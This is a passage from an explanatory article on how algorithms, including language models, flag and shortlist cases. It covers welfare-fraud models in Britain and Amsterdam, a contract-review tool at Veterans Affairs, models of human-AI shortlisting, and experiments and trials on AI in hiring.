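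A narrow reading of the answer is compatible with the advances model. A request for an advance is separate from the claim for Universal Credit, and an employee's review before payment may not count as a fraud investigation. The word "directly" also excludes any system in which an employee looks at the case before an investigator does. But the department had described the model as a fraud control that refers requests to staff, and it had published disparities in referral and refusal by age for 2024–25. Those figures would have provided at least part of the information Spencer seems to have wanted.

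The same answer listed Targeted Case Reviews among the department's measures against fraud and error. In these reviews, staff check existing Universal Credit claims at risk of being incorrect. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to identify claims for review. The department said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

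Both statements can be true. If a model picks a claim and a reviewer examines it and then passes it to fraud investigators, the model has not referred anything directly. The department could give Parliament the same answer no matter how many of the reviewed claims a model had chosen. To learn the model's role, Parliament would have to ask how each claim came to be reviewed.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

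Amsterdam tried to replace the caseworkers who flag welfare applications for investigation with a model. A caseworker reads every application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019, partly to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

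The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, avoid bias, and do better than its caseworkers. The last aim sets a more demanding baseline than the British one, because a model can easily beat random choice and still be worse than an experienced caseworker.

Smart Check used 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Smart Check flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56.

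A flag led to several further steps. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, sets them out:

1. An enforcement employee checked whether the application really merited investigation.
2. If it did, a second enforcement employee investigated and gave an opinion.
3. An employee of the income department made the formal decision.

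Because someone still handled every application, income staff could also send an unflagged one for investigation if something in it worried them. Staff could therefore correct Smart Check's false negatives, which was not possible with the British model.

DWP hides its model from the employees who review cases, whereas Amsterdam chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow and trained employees to use that information without trusting it too much. Employees need to see the model's reasons to spot bad ones. But showing them the reasons means the flag also works as advice, which makes it harder to tell whether the model changes outcomes by selecting the cases or by influencing the people who examine them.

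### Which errors to share equally

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained this first version's results by nationality. Roughly half of the cases in those results merited investigation, a much higher share than caseworkers normally flag.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
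| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 26% | 44% |

Dutch applicants fared worse on the third measure, because flags on them were more often mistaken, and non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the other three. The measures conflict because a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation. When groups differ in this way, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

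Amsterdam chose the second measure, aiming for the same share of each whole group to be wrongly flagged, because it saw an unnecessary investigation as a burden that groups should bear equally. The British model would fail this standard. It refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and employees clear them at least as often once referred, so non-UK nationals are at least 2.27 times as likely to be flagged and then cleared. DWP focuses on how often referrals prove correct, which is closer to the third measure. That rate is nearly equal for the two groups.

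To fix its model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had merited investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, this almost removed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. In 2023, the city tried it on live applications.

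### The pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, so it did not reduce investigations, and a flagged application was about as likely as before to merit one. The bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

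It is unclear how directly the model was compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old selection process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both accounts may be right, since according to the city's register, employees did check applications, but only after the model had labelled them. If so, the baseline came from caseworkers' earlier selections, and some of the difference between those and the model's could reflect a change in who was applying.

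Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such a mix will overestimate the risk of ordinary applicants unless its designers correct for the difference.

We can roughly estimate the size of the error. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If half of the training cases merited investigation, the odds before reading an application were 1 to 1, so the details of this application multiplied them by 1.27. If only 7% of real applicants merit investigation, the odds start at 7 to 93, and the same details raise them to about 9 to 93. An applicant just above the cut-off would then have had about a 9% chance of meriting investigation, instead of 56%. For that chance to be 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of about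 0.94.

A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not necessarily have removed the bias. Chance may explain part of the reversal. If the model wrongly flagged 110 people in the pilot, out of equal numbers of male and female applicants, a 22% difference would mean about 60 women and 50 men. An unbiased process would produce a gap at least that large almost 40% of the time. The real number of wrongful flags may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation. Still, 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing errors between groups.

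Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. But the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating against real applicants, and in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It had once projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

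Amsterdam then went back to letting caseworkers select cases, a process its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that going back was also a decision, though people hardly treated it as one. The objection is fair with regard to bias, since the pilot and the old process erred in similar directions. But the city had already shown that the model led to more investigations without better results, which was a good reason to stop using it even if the two were equally biased.

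Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a flag would lead to an offer of help instead of an investigation.

### A flag from a language model

Smart Check's designers had to choose training data and a numerical cut-off, but with a large language model, a designer can create a flag by describing in ordinary English what to look for. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used this method on contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, described the tool in June 2025.

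The software engineer Sahil Lavingia instructed the model to label contracts "munchable" if the department could do without them. He told it to spare contracts for direct patient care and to mark those for work several steps removed from that care, or for services the department's own staff could provide. The model marked more than 2,000 contracts, and the unmarked ones continued.

ProPublica found basic errors in how the tool worked. It gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so the model often judged long contracts by their opening pages. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The instructions also required the model to judge whether staff could take over the work, but included no information about what staff could do. A better model could have read the contracts more accurately, but it would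 still have lacked that information.

Lavingia acknowledged that the tool made mistakes and said nobody should simply act on its output. The department defended the review and said its employees assessed contracts before cancelling them. ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts that the tool had marked, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The department was looking for savings anyway and might have cancelled some of these contracts without the tool, so that number alone is not enough to tell how much difference the tool made.

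## Shortlisting: how much a choice among a few leaves open

If a person's opinion of each option doesn't depend on what else is listed, a shortlist changes the result only when it omits the option the person would have picked from the full pool. How often this happens depends on how well the person and the algorithm judge the options, and on whether they make the same mistakes.

In the model by Donahue and colleagues, an algorithm helps a person pick the best of n items. Both rank all the items from best to worst, with some errors. The algorithm passes its top k to the person, who picks whichever of those they ranked highest.

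### Two routes out of three

Suppose a driver has three routes, A, B and C, of which A is the fastest and C the slowest. A navigation app shows the driver its two highest-ranked routes, and the driver has to take one of them. The app has traffic data and the driver knows the roads, so their errors are independent.

Donahue and colleagues describe the errors with the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings. It counts the pairs of items that a ranking puts in the wrong order. The ranking C, A, B has two such pairs, because C comes before both A and B. Each additional wrong pair makes a ranking less likely by the same factor. If d(π) is the number of wrong pairs in a ranking π, the probability of that ranking is

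P(π) = e^(−φ·d(π)) ÷ Z.

Here φ measures accuracy, so rankings close to the true order become more likely as φ increases. Z, the sum of e^(−φ·d) over all possible rankings, makes the probabilities add up to 1. When φ is 1, each additional wrong pair makes a ranking about 2.7 times less likely, and Z for three routes is 2.056.

| Ranking | Wrong pairs | e^(−d) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
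| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 48.6% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.050 | 2.4% |

A driver who chooses alone takes route A whenever they rank it first, which happens 48.6% + 17.9% = 66.5% of the time. The app is equally accurate, so it would pick A just as often.

When the app and the driver work together, the app omits the route it ranks last, and the driver chooses between the other two. The driver ranks A above B in the first, second and fifth rows of the table, or 73.1% of the time, and ranks A above C 84.4% of the time.

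| Route the app omits | How often | Chance that the driver then picks A | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 66.5% | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| B | 24.5% | 84.4% | 20.7% |
| A | 9.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 69.3% |

Together the driver and the app find the fastest route 69.3% of the time, more often than either does alone. But the app omits A 9.0% of the time, so even a driver who never made mistakes would take the fastest route only 91.0% of the time with this app, compared with 100% without it.

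The list changes the driver's choice when the app omits the driver's favourite route. The chance of this is 66.5% × 9.0% for route A, 24.5% × 24.5% for route B and 9.0% × 66.5% for route C. Each product is about 6.0%, so the list changes 18.0% of choices. In the 6.0% where the driver wanted A and the app omits it, the list turns a right choice into a wrong one. In the other 12.0%, the driver was about to make a mistake. The list corrects the mistake in 8.8% of all choices, and in the remaining 3.2% the driver moves from one slower route to the other. The share of right choices therefore rises by only 8.8 − 6.0 = 2.8 points, although the list changes almost one choice in five.

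An observer would have trouble noticing this, because the driver rejects the app's first choice 38% of the time, which looks like a good deal of independence.

### When the list helps

Donahue and colleagues prove that a list of two always helps if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and make independent errors, however many items there are. Their proof matches each case in which the person and algorithm together succeed but the algorithm alone would have failed with a case in which the reverse happens. Suppose the app ranks the routes C, A, B and the driver ranks them A, B, C. The app shows C and A, and the driver rightly picks A. Now swap A and C in both rankings, so that the app ranks the routes A, C, B and the driver ranks them C, B, A. The driver now wrongly picks C. The two rankings put two pairs of routes in the wrong order before the swap and four after it, so the success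 is more likely than the failure. Donahue and colleagues show that each success is at least as likely as the failure it is matched with, and sometimes more likely.

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, extend this to lists of any length from two items to one fewer than the full pool. They keep the assumption of equal accuracy, an assumption that matters a great deal. Raising φ from 1 to 1.3 increases the share of right choices that a driver or an app makes alone from 66.5% to 74.2%.

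| Driver alone | App alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| 74.2% | 66.5% | 74.3% |
| 66.5% | 74.2% | 71.4% |

In the last row, the app alone would be right more often than the pair. When the driver alone is right 66.5% of the time, the pair does better than either member only if the app alone is right between about 59% and 70% of the time. This range extends further below the driver's accuracy than above it because the driver, who chooses last, has to pick the best route, while the app only has to avoid ranking it last. An organisation that buys a tool because it is more accurate than the staff may therefore lose accuracy by having staff choose from the tool's shortlist instead of using the tool alone, although the staff will still do better than they would unaided.

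The other important assumption is independence. Donahue and colleagues also consider a person who takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth and then makes errors in following it. This could happen when a list shows the options in order of score. In the route example, this driver picks the app's first choice 73.1% of the time and its second choice 26.9% of the time. The app ranks A first 66.5% of the time and second 24.5% of the time, so the driver ends up on A in 66.5% × 73.1% + 24.5% × 26.9% = 55.2% of cases. That is 11 percentage points worse than the app alone, because the driver adds mistakes but no information.

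Donahue and colleagues prove that such a pair always does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate the person and the algorithm are, if the shortlist has at least two options and leaves something out. Few people would ignore their own knowledge so completely. In simulations with five items and weaker anchoring, the pair could still do better than either the person or the algorithm alone, mainly when the anchoring was slight or the list was short. Even without anchoring, a person and an algorithm that rely on the same information can make the same mistakes.

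### When the person wants something else

So far the driver has wanted the fastest route, which is also what the app selects for. Suppose another driver prefers scenery, and C is the most scenic route and A the least. This driver would pick C unaided 66.5% of the time. But the app omits C 66.5% of the time, so with the app the driver picks C only 27.2% of the time. The list now changes 51% of choices instead of 18%, although the app, the length of the list and the driver's skill are the same.

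Song and colleagues study this problem for a single algorithm that serves many people. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, an algorithm that maximizes total benefit will serve the majority and can leave the minority worse off than if they had chosen alone. Some randomness in the list can help, because the list then occasionally includes an option that the minority values highly, with little loss to the majority. Song and colleagues prove that in some settings a noisy algorithm benefits every user while a more accurate one does not.

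Song and colleagues also find that some disagreement can help the person. Suppose an app always identified the fastest route, A. If it showed the driver A and B, the driver would pick A 73.1% of the time. If it showed A and C, that would rise to 84.4%, because C is easier to rule out. An app that makes as many errors as before also does better if it aims for the order A, C, B instead of the true order, A, B, C. The success rate of the driver and app together then rises from 69.3% to 74.0%. Song and colleagues prove that when only the best item has any value, the most helpful algorithm puts it first and the others in reverse order.

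This advice is riskier when the other options differ in value, because a driver who chooses wrongly will end up on the slowest route. It also improves accuracy by making the choice easier, which makes the list more like a plain recommendation. A manager given a shortlist of one strong candidate and one hopeless one still makes the formal decision but has little real choice.

### Requiring people to choose from a set

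Experiments support the idea that restricting people's options can improve their choices. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked 2,751 people recruited online to label distorted photographs. The 1,200 photographs fell into 16 categories, such as bears, chairs and trucks, and the participants gave 194,407 answers. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and an image classifier 84.8%.

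For each photograph, the classifier produced a shortlist of possible labels, called a prediction set. A method called conformal prediction determined its length. The designers choose how often the set should contain the right label, say 95% of the time. They use photographs with known labels, here 120 of them, to find the score cut-off that achieves this, then apply the same cut-off to new photographs. The set is longer when the classifier is less certain. People who must choose from the set can then be right at most 95% of the time.

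In one version, participants had to choose from the set. In the other, they could pick "Other" and give a label from outside it. The strict version was more accurate across all the cut-offs worth considering, even though the other version let people correct the classifier's omissions.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez point out that people using the lenient version gave a wrong answer when the right label was in the set more often than they found a right label outside it. This doesn't fully explain the result, because people who have to choose from the set can also choose wrongly. But it shows that the participants were poor at judging when to leave the set, a judgement they don't have to make in the strict version. Doctors or caseworkers with information that the classifier lacks might judge this better than people recruited online to look at blurred photographs.

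In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on a series of connected decisions. They had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player chose one burning square to put out, while the fire could spread from the others. An AI system scored the burning squares and let the player choose only among those whose scores were within a set margin of the best. The designers could vary this margin from 0, which left little or no choice, to 1, which left every burning square open.

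At the best setting, players scored 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The score counts squares lost to the fire, so for every 100 squares that unaided players lost, the AI alone lost about 72 and the pair about 70. Most of the improvement came from the AI, and the players' remaining choices added a little. The researchers chose the best setting from the same games, so luck may account for part of the 2.31%. However, the advantage over the AI was statistically significant when they pooled the settings from 0.08 to 0.12, which gave players only a narrow choice.

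Removing options does not always improve decisions. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a delivery drone and had a few seconds to choose an action when the drone got into trouble. The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants a simulated AI had blocked all but four, two or one of them. The right action was always available in the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy.

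People with a single action available did much better than the rest. But people with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, although someone guessing at random would be right half the time with two and a sixth of the time with six. The AI removed the least suitable actions first, and participants would probably have avoided most of those anyway. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. Still, the result suggests that the number of options removed is a poor measure of how much a shortlist changes people's choices.

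Faas and colleagues then put everyone through a tenth round in which every action led to a crash. People offered one action felt less morally responsible than the others, while those offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six. The people offered one action did not hold the system's developer more responsible instead. They could have rejected the action but did so only about 3% of the time, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

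This result could tempt designers to add a token second option so that staff still feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that it is unreasonable to hold a person responsible when the list contains one suitable action and one unsuitable one. The helpful two-route list in Song and colleagues' model is close to a pseudo-choice.

### Right answers that the list omits

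A list that improves average accuracy can still make some decisions worse. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) say in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* that a system causes counterfactual harm when a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. For example, a doctor who would have recognised a rare disease alone might misdiagnose it because the software left it off the list of possible diagnoses.

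One can estimate this harm before anyone uses the system. People first decide a sample of cases unaided, and the designers then count how often the person was right and the set would have omitted the right answer:

harm = share of cases where the person alone is right and the set omits the right answer.

In the route example, this is the 6.0% of cases in which the driver wanted A and the app omitted it. The formula assumes that anyone who can find the right answer among all the options can also find it on a shorter list that includes it. This sounds reasonable, but no experiment can verify it, because nobody can make the same decision with and without the list under identical conditions.

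Straitouri and colleagues therefore offer a weaker assumption, that people do at least as well on average with a shorter list if it contains the right answer. Experiments can check this assumption, but it gives only a range. The formula above gives the lower limit, and the upper limit adds all the cases in which the person alone is wrong and the list contains the right answer. For the route example, the range is 6.0% to 36.5%, which is too wide to be very useful. Straitouri and colleagues also found that the gap between the limits was often large.

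They tested the method on the distorted photographs with five different classifiers. Every setting that restricted people's choices caused some harm. The settings with the highest average accuracy harmed more than 1% of decisions, so a designer had to give up some accuracy to keep harm below 1%. All of this requires cases with known right answers, which are much easier to get for photographs of trucks than for job applicants.

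*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a different approach, in which the person first names a set of plausible answers. The algorithm then combines that set with its own information to produce a joint set, with a limit on counterfactual harm. This should protect an answer that only the person had thought of. It would save less time than an ordinary shortlist, because the person has to look at the full range of options first.

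The length of the list can also disadvantage some groups. If one group is harder to label, the classifier's lists will omit the right answer more often for that group. Designers can correct this by giving the group longer lists, but people then find it harder to choose correctly from them. In an experiment reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), people's results were more closely related to the length of the lists than to how often the lists contained the right answer. The paper therefore recommends giving each group lists of similar length, even though the right answer will then be missing more often for the group that is harder to label.

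### How the other options affect the choice

The Mallows model assumes that the person has a ranking before seeing the list. Adding an option can then make the others less popular, but never more popular. Psychologists have found exceptions. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which people could have either $6 or a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% took it, but 46% took the nice pen.

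Huber, Payne and Puto first studied the decoy effect, also known as the attraction effect, in 1982. As *Instructed to Bias* (2023) explains, they added a third option, the decoy, that was worse than one of the two original options in every respect but not worse than the other in every respect. The decoy therefore made the first of these look good by comparison.

One explanation is that people judge options by how they rank on each feature. Suppose one flat is closer to work and another is cheaper. Each ranks first on one feature and second on the other, so they tie. Now add a third flat that is more expensive than both, further away than the close one and nearer than the cheap one. The close flat's ranks stay the same, but the cheap flat drops to third for distance, so a person who adds up the ranks will now prefer the close flat. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over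 Attributes* (2026) shows formally how a decoy like the third flat can reverse a choice by changing ranks, even if people consider the same features throughout.

*Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that studies have found the effect for products including cars, computers, beer and apartments. There is also some evidence from search results. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) describes earlier work by Eickhoff in which people judging the relevance of documents tended to rate an irrelevant one higher when a clearly worse one appeared beside it.

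But other researchers have failed to find the effect. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) found none when people chose between lotteries. It also cites three studies that found none in realistic choices described without numbers, by Frederick and colleagues, Yang and Lynn, and Trendl and colleagues. In another lottery experiment, *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) found statistical support for the effect only when considering the options took an intermediate amount of effort.

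If decoy effects do depend on numbers, a shortlist that shows a table of scores is more likely to produce them than one that leads to interviews or site visits. A decoy can appear without anyone planting it, because an algorithm that selects by a single score will often choose several similar options, and one of them may be slightly worse than another in every respect. In Song and colleagues' model, a weak rival helps the person recognise the best option. A decoy instead makes people more likely to choose the option it most resembles, which may not be the best one.

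## Shortlists of job applicants

The best evidence on hiring software comes from trials that compare two ways of choosing whom to interview, because employers rarely learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. Lawsuits also provide evidence, because they make suppliers describe what their software does.

### The hiring funnel

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruitment into five stages: designing the job, finding candidates, screening, interviewing and making an offer. Recruiters call this a funnel because fewer people remain at each stage. Suppose the hiring manager with 500 applications now has a recruiter to help, and the number of candidates falls as follows.

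| Step | Who or what can end an application | Still in the running | What the record is likely to hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knock-out questions | A fixed rule that the employer chose | 400 | The answer and the rule |
| Score | Nothing, unless the employer sets a cut-off | 400 | A number or a label |
| Ranked list | The recruiter stops reading | 50 | The order, and perhaps which files the recruiter opened |
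| Recruiter's view | The recruiter | 10 | A status, sometimes with a reason |
| Interview | The hiring manager | 1 | Notes, marks or a recording |
| Offer | The employer or the applicant | 1 hired | A letter and a reply |

People considered and rejected only 49 of the 499 unsuccessful applicants. A fixed rule removed 100 more, and the recruiter never opened the other 350 applications.

A knock-out question is about something the employer considers essential, such as a driving licence. The software only applies the employer's rule, so the employer is clearly responsible for it. The supplier has more influence when the software scores applicants. Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, sells a feature called Candidate Skills Match. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the feature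 extracts the skills from a job advertisement and an application, compares them, and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

A recruiter who opens only the "strong" applications in effect rejects everyone labelled "low", although the label itself doesn't reject anyone. The employer's files may then show the same status for an applicant whose application the recruiter read and turned down as for one whose application nobody read. Workday stores the applications and can see which customers have turned on its AI features. With a customer's consent, it can also look up the label an applicant received.

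Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals in late 2025 about how they use generative AI. Most felt that they made the decisions. One said an AI agent approved about 15% of applicants, whom she could "almost blindly" move on to interviews. She still felt in control because she had instructed the agent and was responsible for the result. Another didn't check which applicants her filter had removed, because she trusted it.

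AI also affected the stages before and after screening. Some recruiters had it write the job description, the interview questions and the marking scheme. One gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. The sample is small and includes only people who already used these tools, so it can't show how typical these habits are. But it suggests that a manager can interview candidates in person and still depend on AI for the criteria and the notes.

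### Trials that changed who reached an employer

Horton (2017), in *The Effects of Algorithmic Labor Market Recommendations*, ran an experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. Software recommended suitable workers to a random selection of employers who had posted jobs, and the employers could invite these workers to apply. For technical jobs, employers who got recommendations were 20% more likely to hire someone. Horton found no evidence that the extra hires displaced other applicants. The recommendations helped most with jobs that were likely to attract few applicants.

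The algorithm here changed the outcome by adding names, and employers could still see everyone who had applied. The result is therefore good evidence that people act on what software shows them, but it doesn't measure what they lose when software removes names.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, looked at who gets left out. An ordinary screening model learns from people the company has interviewed before. It knows little about kinds of applicants the company has rarely interviewed, and if it scores them low, the company never gathers the data that could correct the score. Their alternative adds a bonus for uncertainty:

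score = estimated chance of success + bonus for uncertainty.

Suppose one applicant resembles hundreds of past interviewees and has an estimated chance of 30%, with a bonus of 2 points. Another has an unusual background and an estimated chance of 25%, but so few similar people have had interviews that the bonus is 10 points. The ordinary model ranks the first applicant higher, while the exploring model ranks the second higher, by 35 to 32. As the company interviews more people like the second applicant, the estimate becomes more certain and the bonus shrinks.

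Li, Raymond and Bergman tested this on a large American company's records of past applications for professional jobs. Both kinds of model selected people who were more likely to be hired than those the company's screeners had selected. But the ordinary model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, while the exploring model made the group more diverse. This was not a live trial, and the records included outcomes only for people who got an interview, so the researchers had to estimate how the others would have done. They also defined success as an offer from the same company, so a model that matched any prejudice among its interviewers would be counted as correct.

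In a field study by Pisanelli, *Computer says 'no'* (2023), screening with a simple language model reduced the gap between men and women in interview invitations by almost two-thirds, compared with recruiters who read the CVs themselves. A tool can thus strongly influence who gets an interview and still treat applicants more equally than the process it replaces.

More recent trials have used AI to conduct the interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters assessed the interviews and made the hiring decisions in every group. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. Since recruiters made all the decisions,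 the AI must have affected offers through what it got applicants to say or how the interview came across to the recruiters.

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior software job either to ordinary CV screening or to a process that began with an AI video interview. Those who got through either process had the same final interview, with human interviewers who did not know which process they had been through. About 53% of those from the AI process passed, compared with 29% from the ordinary one, so the AI process gave interviewers a much better shortlist. But these pass rates don't measure how many good applicants each process rejected, and a stricter first stage could raise the pass rate by itself.

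### Whether people follow a biased list

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what happens when the software prefers one race. They had 528 people complete 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each task, the participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three candidates for interview. The researchers wrote the CVs with a language model and checked that the candidates they meant to compare were about equally qualified. They indicated race through names and membership of student or community groups.

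Each participant did one task without AI, one with balanced recommendations, one with moderately biased ones and one with severely biased ones. In the severe version, a simulated AI recommended every candidate of one race and none of the other. Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. With biased recommendations, they favoured the same group as the AI in up to 90% of cases. They did this whether the bias matched common stereotypes about race and status or went against them.

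The participants could see all five CVs, so they were free to ignore the AI. If the tool had hidden the other candidates, the figure would have been 100%, so seeing every CV protected the disfavoured group in only about one case in ten.

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that people followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time, rather than nearly always. The university interpreted this as a sign that awareness of bias is too weak to cancel it. But each participant saw severe bias in only one list, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. Because the CVs were equal, participants could also reasonably accept the AI's choice without giving up quality. A recruiter who reads hundreds of lists might notice more, or might stop looking. Surati and colleagues point out that the participants were not human resources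 professionals.

Wilson and colleagues found that taking an implicit association test before the screening tasks increased by 13% the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. The test measures how quickly a person links two ideas, in this case race and status. Some employers already use similar tests in bias training. Doubting the AI helped less reliably, since even people who thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed them.

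### When language models write and read the applications

Many applicants now write their applications with a language model, and some employers screen applications with one. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested whether an applicant's choice of model matters in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. They took 50 real CVs for each of ten real job advertisements and had eleven models each write a cover letter for every candidate, producing 5,500 letters. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10.

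The screening models largely agreed on which letters to give high scores to. They gave the lowest scores to letters from two small models that anyone can run free on a laptop, and higher scores to letters from most of the commercial models. The preference weakened when the screening models also had the CV, with the most favoured writer's advantage falling from 0.45 points to 0.12.

Small differences in score can still move people across a cut-off. Pagan and colleagues measured this by having each screener rank 50 candidates by CV alone and treating the top 25 as the shortlist. They then added letters, using one writing tool for the top 25 and another for the bottom 25. Even when the same tool wrote every letter, adding letters pushed an average of 8.2% of the top 25, or about two people, off the shortlist. In the worst combination, using different tools displaced an extra 7.3%, or 1.8 people,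 slightly fewer than adding letters did on its own. The extra loss was smaller in most combinations.

The preferences seem to come from style. The screeners rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement and were easy to read, and measurable features of this kind explained nearly all the differences between writers. The candidates had not applied for these jobs, so real letters might differ more in substance. Pagan and colleagues also expect the models' ranking to change as companies update them.

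Applicants who write their own CVs may face a larger disadvantage. Xu and colleagues' study *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, cited by Pagan and colleagues, found that language models chose CVs they had written over equivalent human-written ones 67–82% of the time. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to reach the shortlist.

An applicant can't rely on using the right model, because a person may read the application next. Several recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they distrust applications that look too perfect, and one treated bold type in a CV as a "yellow flag". Polish that gets an application past the software can therefore count against it with the recruiter. If everyone's letters improve, they also become less useful for telling applicants apart. According to Pagan and colleagues, Galdin and Silbert found that employers on Freelancer.com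 hired high-ability workers 19% less often once AI-written applications became widespread.

### When many employers use the same filter

An applicant overlooked by one employer can apply to another, but this helps less if both use the same software. Suppose the same 500 people apply to ten employers, and each employer's software shortlists ten of them for interview. As in the earlier example, 50 of the 500 are suitable, and each shortlist includes seven of these. A suitable applicant therefore has an 86% chance of being left off any one shortlist.

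If the ten filters make independent errors, the chance of missing all ten shortlists is 0.86¹⁰, or 22%. If the filters are identical, an applicant who misses one shortlist misses all ten, so the chance is 86%. With m different filters, each used by the same number of employers, the chance is 0.86ᵐ.

| Different filters among the ten employers | Suitable people shut out everywhere | Suitable people who get at least one interview |
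| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 22% | 39 |
| 5 | 47% | 26 |
| 2 | 74% | 13 |
| 1 | 86% | 7 |

With one filter, seven suitable people get ten interviews each and the other 43 get none. An audit of a single employer would miss this, because in every row each employer holds ten interviews, seven of them with suitable people. The total number of interviews doesn't change either.

A single filter also hurts employers. The shortlists for the ten vacancies include only seven suitable people, so at least three employers must hire someone unsuitable or nobody. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that employers who share an algorithm can make worse hires overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

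Real filters fall between the extremes. Two employers with the same product can get different results, because their advertisements ask for different skills and they can change the settings. But buying different products doesn't guarantee independence. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, the rankings produced by nine language models had an average correlation above 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of that agreement arose because the study deliberately mixed strong candidates with weaker ones. Human recruiters can also share prejudices, so the labour market never gave applicants fully independent filters like the ten in the table.

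### Who rejected Derek Mobley?

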